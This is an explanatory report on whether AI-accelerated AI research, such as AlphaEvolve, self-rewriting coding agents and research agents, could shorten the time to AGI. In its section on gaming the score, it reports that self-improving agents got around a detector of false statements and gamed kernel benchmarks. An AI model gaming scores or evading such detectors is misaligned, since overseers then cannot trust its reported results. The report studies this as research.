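# Narrow AI as a path to general AI: how far AI-accelerated research could shorten the time to AGI

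## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems now do part of the work of building new AI systems. The *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, reports that they write and run code, fix research software and carry out experiments. If this speeds up research, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, may arrive sooner. Forecasters disagree about how much sooner. Some expect each advance in AI to speed up the next until AI surpasses human researchers, while others expect an ordinary gain, like the one programmers got when they stopped writing machine code by hand.

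The argument for an earlier date is a chain of four claims:

1. AI does some research tasks faster than people do them alone.
2. Research as a whole therefore goes faster.
3. AI capabilities therefore improve faster.
4. AGI therefore comes sooner.

Each "therefore" can fail. AI has helped most with coding, but coding is only part of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, forecasters and policy experts, divides the research into engineering (writing the code for an experiment, keeping it running, fixing bugs) and science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, making sense of odd results, deciding which ideas get computer time). Suppose coding fills a fifth of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole week's work gets done only about 1.2 times as fast, because the other four fifths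 take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a system helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

Faster research does not necessarily lead to faster progress. In a scenario that Toner and colleagues call "fizzle", AI takes over a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. Capabilities also depend on how much computing power is used to train a model, and working faster does not give researchers more of it.

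Finally, capabilities can improve quickly without bringing AGI much closer if the improvement is lopsided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. A company's systems could therefore keep getting better at improving AI software while lagging well behind at most other work.

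For this reason, a speed-up factor (how many times faster something goes with AI than without) means little unless we know what is going faster, which may be a task, a researcher, research as a whole or AI capabilities. In the coding example, the factor is ten for the coding itself but 1.2 for the person's whole week of work.

### Help, feedback and full automation

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AI helps with AI research, that this help produces AI that can help more, and that the research can continue without people.

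Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps with AI research. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" (R&D is research and development) to mean any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research. Automation in this broad sense is well under way.

A feedback loop exists as soon as better AI improves AI research to any degree, because that research then produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, would be new. Their rough estimate in September 2026 was that the loop was not yet strong enough for this, though it seemed to be strengthening.

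AI has not fully automated research. AISI reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Progress could slow even if AI systems ran all of AI research, because each improvement might be harder to reach than the last. Progress could also be fast without full automation. In another of the scenarios that Toner and colleagues describe, AI research moves very rapidly while people stay central to it, because every time AI takes over some tasks, further progress requires a new kind of work that AI cannot yet do. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish what AI could take over from what it does take over, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in research jobs that AI could do equally well at the same cost.

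The phrase "recursive self-improvement" obscures these distinctions. In the loose sense, AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve the next ones, and people may take part at any point. In the strict sense, no people take part. AISI uses the strict sense, and so does *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an Axios news explainer (Scribner, 2026). A company could truthfully say that it has recursive self-improvement in the loose sense but not in the strict sense. The loose sense is more useful for estimating when AGI will arrive, because AI may shorten the time to AGI long before people stop taking part in the research.

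### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of task or a limited range of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or tuning code to run faster. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it plays board games extremely well but can't do anything else.

AGI lies at the other end of the scale, but forecasters define it differently, and two forecasts may disagree only for that reason. In the blog post *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. This definition appears to include physical work, so it is harder to meet than one limited to intellectual work, and a forecaster who uses it should expect a later date.

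Today's large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. A single model can draft a contract, translate a letter and write a program, but its level of skill varies by task. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, note that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and improve a system against a defined measure. They then tested whether recent frontier models could invent a new training technique on their own. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' method gives.

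A plausible reason for the unevenness is that some work, such as making a program run faster, is much easier to score than other work. Toner and colleagues contrast such tasks with "messy" ones, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or lack a clear measure of success. AI evaluations contain far fewer messy tasks than real jobs do, so a model's test results can make it look more general than it is.

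Narrow AI can thus contribute to AGI through specialised systems, the traditional meaning of the term, or through broad models that speed up research mainly at the few tasks they do well. In an estimate of how far AI could shorten the time to AGI, these broad models behave much like narrow systems, even though they cover many subjects.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could presumably do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that it is certain, because even such a machine might not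 set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

Good's version is of little direct help in estimating how soon AGI will arrive, because the acceleration begins only once a machine beyond AGI exists. But the argument requires less than Good assumed, because a machine needs only the ability to design machines to produce a better one, not a talent for poetry or law. The argument therefore also applies to AI that is good at AI research, which might come well before AGI.

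Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also dropped the idea of a single machine. AI research consists of tasks that AI systems can take over one by one. Drexler therefore expected improvement to come from many specialised services spread across a whole field of development, with automation gradually approaching completeness. No agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) has to inspect and rewrite itself. Each system has to do only its own part of the work, and people can keep guiding the whole. Drexler also held that such services could together provide general ability, and said in a talk at the EA Global conference (2018) that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

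In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* considered how AI could speed up science in general, not only AI research. It described AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which Karnofsky called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA could be a single system or a collection in which some systems write papers, others criticise designs, others judge whether a paper is original, and "manager" systems hand out the work. Such a collection might be narrower than AGI, but Karnofsky thought it would be enough to transform the world.

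PASTA sets a high bar in one respect, though, because it has to cover all the human work of research. Karnofsky argued that computers had not already set off an explosion because innovation still depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly, even though computers play a part in it. On this view, automating most of research would bring nothing like the explosion that automating all of it would.

Irpan's post makes a much milder version of the argument that is easy to accept. People who think AGI is far away often picture researchers working towards it with today's tools, but the tools will improve too. Irpan decided that this oversight alone "deserved shaving off a few years". For this and other reasons, such as the unexpected success of larger models, Irpan moved the date for a 50% chance of AGI from 2050 to 2045, and the date for a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035. Irpan says the size of the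 shift was a gut feeling. The post also calculates that if ten separate parts of the research process each become 1.26 times better, the gains multiply to tenfold. Modest tools could therefore produce a large gain, provided that their effects do multiply and no single slow part limits the whole process.

### What goes into AI progress

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress in two stages. In the first, researchers look for better algorithms, using existing AI systems and experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. In the second, a company combines those algorithms with data and training compute, the computing power used to train the model. Forecasters track the resulting model's capabilities with measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

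Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. This matters for the argument because using AI to write experiments faster does not provide more chips to run them on.

Algorithmic efficiency is the measure of how good the methods are: the less computing it takes to train a model to a given ability, the higher the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did by a factor of 700, which works out at about two and a half times a year. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute:

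effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company trains a model with ten units of computing, and its methods are three times as efficient as last year's, the model should be about as capable as one trained with thirty units using last year's methods. This is a simplification, because some of the research that Cunningham and colleagues review suggests that algorithms have improved faster for very large models than for small ones, which would mean no single multiplier is right at every size. Effective compute is still useful because it measures hardware and better algorithms on one scale, which makes it possible to estimate how much a research speed-up contributes.

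Suppose that training compute grows 3.3 times a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total number of AI chips, and that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a common estimate for the main stage of training. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows about tenfold a year. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold every six months, or ninefold a year, and effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year. Because this growth compounds, the speedup is better measured by the time needed to make the same gain. A tenfold gain in effective compute now takes about eight months instead of a year. Capabilities, so far as they follow effective compute, improve about one and a half times as fast rather than twice as fast, because the faster research doesn't speed up the growth in training compute.

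### From contributions to a date

An estimate of how much sooner AGI will come can follow the same chain. It starts with what AI has already contributed to AI research and how much working time those contributions save. The next step is to subtract the time lost to bottlenecks, as in the coding example, and then allow for diminishing returns, since each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) covers much of this chain for software alone. It discusses where AI progress comes from, then the returns to software research, and then whether a shortage of computing power or the time it takes to train new systems would hold progress back.

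An estimate made by multiplying several uncertain factors can be far off, so it should be checked against how much AI progress has actually sped up. Even a clear speedup would not confirm the estimate, because companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, addressed this problem when it defined "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the definition's two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own work rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

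Two other factors can change the estimate. AI also speeds up other sciences, and some of their results, such as better chips or cheaper energy, help AI research. And the abilities that improve fastest may not be the ones AI still needs to become AGI, in which case part of the measured speed-up does not bring AGI closer.

How much sooner AGI arrives depends both on how much progress towards it speeds up and on how much work remains when the speed-up begins. If the pace doubles ten years before AGI would otherwise have arrived, AGI comes five years sooner, but if it doubles only one year before, AGI comes six months sooner.

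## What specialised systems have improved in AI software

The clearest record of AI contributing to AI research comes from systems that improve one piece of software at a time, because engineers can measure how much faster or more accurate the new version is. Nearly all of these systems run the same loop:

1. Propose a change to a program or a design.
2. Run the changed version.
3. Score the result automatically.
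4. Keep the best versions, and start the next round of proposals from them.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer using Google's AlphaEvolve first writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate program. Language models then suggest changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that supplies the starting points for later attempts. The database also keeps some variety so that the search does not spend all its time refining one idea. This method cannot be used for work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

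### From neural architecture search to AlphaEvolve

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to design others, a method they called neural architecture search. The first network, the controller, generated a plan that specified details such as the size of each layer. The system trained a network built to that plan, measured its accuracy on examples kept out of training, and used the result as a reward to train the controller to produce better plans. The designs rivalled the best human ones on a standard image-recognition test, and Google later used methods derived from this one to design image models for phones. But the search took a great deal of computation, because scoring each proposal meant training a whole network, and the controller could only combine building blocks that people had chosen for it. Human researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's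 language models, in 2017.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the loop to algorithms. In 2022, its AlphaTensor system looked for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps by playing a game in which shorter methods scored higher. Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, so a better general method would have been valuable. For four-by-four matrices, however, AlphaTensor beat the known methods only in binary arithmetic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis notes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind could not extend AlphaTensor to other kinds of problem.

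In 2023, AlphaDev built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Its routines for short lists went into a widely used C++ library, but AI research gained little from them because sorting is a small part of the work of training a language model.

FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model to write the proposals. The model rewrote a short function, an evaluator tested each version, and the best versions went back into the model's prompt. DeepMind had applied FunSearch to only four mathematical problems when it announced the system, and each search took millions of attempts. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands, which Davis found remarkable.

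Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name that rewrites whole programs. A small, fast model from Google's Gemini family supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. Since the language models can change any program, people no longer have to invent a new game for each problem, as they did for AlphaTensor. They still have to supply a way to score the programs automatically, so AlphaEvolve is a narrow system despite the broad models inside it.

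Three of AlphaEvolve's early results are relevant to AI software. It made a kernel (a small program that runs one heavy calculation on a chip) 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, which handles a central step in transformers, by up to 32.5%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, that rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power.

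Another result from the same announcement attracted more attention. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. The faster kernel in Gemini's training came from a separate result, in which AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide a large multiplication into pieces. Davis doubts that the 48-multiplication method has much practical value. Many applications use real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications.

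AlphaEvolve has since become a routine tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of its first year, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the product announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system of the same kind and compares it with two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

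Google researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design networks, at a much smaller scale than Zoph and Le did. They gave it a simple probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and asked for a better design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the simple probe and the best performance possible. Probes take little compute to train, which makes them much easier to improve this way than a whole language model.

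### How much a faster part saves

People sometimes read a 23% gain in a kernel as a 23% gain in AI training. To convert one into the other, suppose that a part takes up a share *s* of training time and becomes *g* times as fast. It now takes *s*/*g*, so the saving is

saving = s(1 − 1/g)

For the Gemini kernel, *g* is 1.23, so 1 − 1/*g* is about 0.19. The speedup saved 1% of total training time, and dividing 0.01 by 0.19 puts the kernel's share of that time at about 5%. (If "23% faster" means the kernel takes 23% less time, its share is about 4%.) A kernel that took no time would therefore have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

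The next step is to express the 1% saving as time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the number of days of ordinary progress that a 1% saving is worth is

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days

where ln is the natural logarithm, which the formula needs because the growth compounds. The answer depends on the yearly rate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite an estimate of about sixfold for recent models, which makes the saving worth two days. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold for the whole training process, which makes it worth a day and a half.

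The conversion is slightly imprecise. A faster kernel finishes the calculations needed to train a model sooner, as extra chips would, but doesn't reduce their number, so strictly it is not a gain in algorithmic efficiency. However, effective compute is hardware compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a 1% saving has the same effect on it whether it comes from hardware or algorithms.

Similarly, recovering 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres is like owning 0.7% more chips. A company whose stock of chips grows 3.3 times a year, as in the earlier example of effective compute, adds that many in about two days. Google also uses its data centres for search, video and much else, so AI research received only part of this benefit.

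Gains as small as three days can matter because they add up. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past improvement in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, and a smaller part to breakthroughs like the transformer. If efficiency triples each year, that equals about 110 separate savings of 1%. To double the pace, AI would have to supply another 110 a year beyond what people would have found anyway. Google's two announcements describe selected successes, so they don't show how close AlphaEvolve comes to this. Davis asked DeepMind to publish the failures as well, along with the human time and computing power that each result took.

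Klarna's result is far larger by the same formula, because doubling the speed of the whole training process halves the time it takes. A plausible reason is that Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training heavily, while Klarna's model had more room for improvement. If so, gains at ordinary companies don't reliably predict gains at the companies closest to AGI.

AlphaEvolve also saves engineers' time. Google DeepMind says it cuts the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This is separate from the 1% saving in computing time, and its value depends on what the engineers do instead.

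### Why gains can come in spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, and they show why this could produce a "growth spurt" instead of lasting acceleration. In their model, training depends on two algorithms with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and AI improves only the second. If both are necessary and their computing costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

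1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each part costs 50 units of computing at the start, and AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of the second part:

| Doublings of A₂ | Cost of part 1 | Cost of part 2 | Total cost | Overall gain from the latest doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 times |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.20 times |
| 3 | 50 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.11 times |
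| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 1.06 times |

AI has made the second part 16 times as efficient, but training as a whole is less than twice as efficient, and further work on the second part cannot raise the overall gain above a factor of two. The elasticity of overall efficiency to the second part (the percentage change in overall efficiency when the second part's efficiency rises by one percent) falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.06 after four doublings.

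The elasticity is one link in a feedback loop. A better second algorithm makes training more efficient, which produces a more capable AI, which improves the second algorithm faster. As the elasticity falls towards zero, so does the strength of the whole loop. Progress could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at first and later fail to meet it, even though the AI is as good at its part of the work as before.

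A spurt can also end because the algorithm has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's potential, which can at most double in speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still have much room to improve.

Another spurt can start if AI begins to help with the neglected part. AlphaEvolve has moved from target to target in this way, covering scheduling, kernels, memory and chip circuits. But the remaining targets may be harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it, and smaller boosts for network architectures. Zoph and Le faced that difficulty in 2016, when they had to train a network to judge each design. A forecaster who measures AI's help during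 a spurt in kernel optimisation and extends the trend for five years is likely to expect AGI too soon.

### Agents that rewrite agent code

AlphaEvolve makes Gemini cheaper to train, but people still maintain AlphaEvolve. Several newer systems apply the loop to the code of AI agents themselves. They rewrite the harness, the program that controls what information the language model gets, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. The model itself stays unchanged.

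*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older proposal, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the newer system uses tests instead. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Weak agents are kept because their descendants sometimes perform well.

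After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step for reviewing their own solutions. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, reports a similar rise, from 17% to 53%, on a sample of SWE-bench problems.

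AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, targets research instead of general coding. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a set of AI research tasks, such as training a model to be more accurate. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. Each version of the research agent gets the same dollar budget, so it can't score higher simply by using more computing power.

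AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites, of which it accepted seven. The research agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks.

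The human-built agent did the rewriting in the outer loop, so the eight days of AI work drew on the two years of human work and should not be treated as equivalent to them. AIDE² kept improving the inner agent but used the human-built agent throughout the run to make each improvement.

### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents. Only the second ability can make each improvement easier than the last. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for when a system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Sunehag counts this as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from each system to the next.

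The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. A test with a fixed improver gives this some support. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), reports that this version reached 39% on SWE-bench, against 50% for the full system. Of the full system's 30-point gain, 19 points were available without any improvement in the improver, and the other 11 appeared when the improver could change too.

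Even in coding, though, the two abilities are only loosely matched. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts its potential for further self-improvement. A loop that always builds on the highest scorer may pass over an agent that would produce better descendants.

Outside coding, there is less reason to expect that getting better at a task will make an agent better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could learn to write better poems without getting better at editing its own code. The paper extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make improvements, and it measures skill at improvement directly. In the test, the improver is held fixed and gets 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task. Its score is how much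 better the best of these agents performs than the starting agent.

The new task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver and improvers from the older system typically achieved no gain in 50 attempts. Improvers that had developed on two unrelated tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, achieved large gains. They had acquired generally useful methods, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance.

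This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can become better at improving AI systems. However, the first grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later gain may come from fixing that. The underlying language model and the tests also stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test on AIDE². They had the best agent from the first 50 rounds rewrite agents, and had the human-built agent that produced it do the same task for comparison. Each did three runs of 50 rounds from the same starting code. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the AI-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The AI-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 rounds, while the human-built one took about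 40.

Reaching the same result in half the rounds would count as recursive gain under Sunehag's definition. But with only three runs on each side and large variation between them, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco ranks self-improving systems on four levels. At level 0, the loop works but people improve the system faster. At level 1, the loop yields more improvement for the resources spent than human development does. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on a constant budget. Weco claims only level 1 for AIDE².

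Progress could still speed up even if this test gave a negative result. Sunehag notes that this can happen while each improvement takes more work, provided the amount of work grows fast enough. A company that runs a thousand copies of AIDE² instead of ten may get more improvements per month even if the agent never gets better at making improvements. But the company has to pay for the extra computing power, so this kind of acceleration depends on outside inputs.

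### Gaming the score and paying for the checks

A loop that selects for a high score will also select for tricks that raise the score without doing the job. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 recounts that when Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce its agents' false statements, it sometimes found ways around the detector for those statements instead.

Srikanth and colleagues measured the problem by asking agents to make kernels faster in an isolated test, then putting the results into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up survived. The original agent gamed the score in 55% of cases, the final AI-improved agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but about a third of the final agent's results still looked better than they were. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time is better evidence of progress than a kernel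 benchmark, because it was measured on the whole training job.

As one defence, AIDE² gives the research agent a public score to guide its work but selects agents by a private score on data they never see. People also have to look into suspicious results. In the work on Gemini probes, the researchers repeatedly ran AlphaEvolve, compared the score it was optimising with results on separate data, and tried to find out why the results on separate data were worse. This checking uses up some of the expert time that the automated search saves.

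Checking uses a lot of computing power, too. *The RSI Tax* (2026) counts the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that agents use to improve themselves as they work through a series of tasks. It finds that repeated verification can use more tokens than the tasks themselves. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that verification made up between 75% and 94% of the computing power used for self-improvement. Much of the computing power also went on material that the agents never used again.

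Cheaper checks bring a different risk. Because scores vary by chance from run to run, a loop may accept a worse agent after one lucky score, and every later rewrite then builds on that mistake. More repetitions would reduce the risk, but Srikanth and colleagues could not afford enough even to get a conclusive result from their ignition test.

Some of the testing may be avoidable. Huxiu describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that compares the code of several candidate agents and merges their useful features, without testing each candidate on full tasks. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. ELITE's developers still had to run the full benchmark at the end to find out whether the merged agent was better.

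## Whether AI agents can do research work, and how much time they save

Systems like AlphaEvolve need problems whose solutions can be scored. Much research work is not like this, and AI companies now give a growing share of it to general-purpose agents. How much this speeds up research depends on which tasks the agents complete properly and how much time people save after explaining each task and checking the result. Company data and outside tests show fairly well what agents can complete. The evidence on time saved is much weaker, although most estimates of AI's effect on research rely on it.

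### Jobs that agents finish alone

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had built an "automated research intern". It means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To show what researchers use agents for, OpenAI divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme by the research institute Epoch AI:

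1. Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design: come up with research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build: write code and assemble datasets.
4. Run: operate training runs, tests, hardware and finished models.
5. Analyse: study experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate: pass on findings, feedback and decisions.

In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share of the agents' output. By August, agents were producing more in every category, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of output, but describing a decision takes fewer words than writing a program, so that share probably understates how much researchers consult agents about plans.

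Researchers' behaviour suggests that AI agents do help them with technical problems. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people began asking these questions instead.

OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

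OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated how often agents finished a task with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would have needed:

| Estimated human time | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
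| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not explain the whole rise in the success rate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could bias the trend either way. Even with the same model, the success rate would rise if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, and fall if they gave agents harder ones.

The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, incorrectly gives a 75% failure rate for the second group, although that 75% includes tasks that agents completed with some help.

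Converting a success rate into a time saving takes a further step. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and that the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is

0.5 + 3(1 − p) hours

and OpenAI's success rates give the following results:

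| Unaided success rate | Expected hours of human time | Speed-up factor for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% (2–4 hour tasks, March) | 2.81 | 1.07 |
| 46% (2–4 hour tasks, October) | 2.12 | 1.42 |
| 25% (code for running finished models) | 2.75 | 1.09 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.13 | 2.65 |

With these made-up times, an agent that succeeds in less than 17% of attempts takes up more time than it saves. Researchers can save more time than the formula gives by stepping in early and keeping the usable parts of a failed attempt, but they save less when they miss a mistake and build on it.

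### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals.

The clearest result on execution comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a real-world training speed-up, since its size depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The task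 is also the kind of problem AlphaEvolve handles.

In a project from April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents design and run experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success as the share closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The project is evidence that agents can invent and test ideas once somebody has found a way to score them, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have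 chosen a worthwhile research question themselves.

To study judgement more directly, Anthropic searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

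These figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong. A footnote gives the result for 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How often Claude would have the better idea in ordinary work therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they do so at one step in five, the combined rate is

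0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

A second opinion that is better 29% of the time could still be useful to someone who can recognise the good suggestions, but an agent working alone would have to follow the bad ones too. The judgments are also uncertain, because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led and could only estimate where Claude's would have led.

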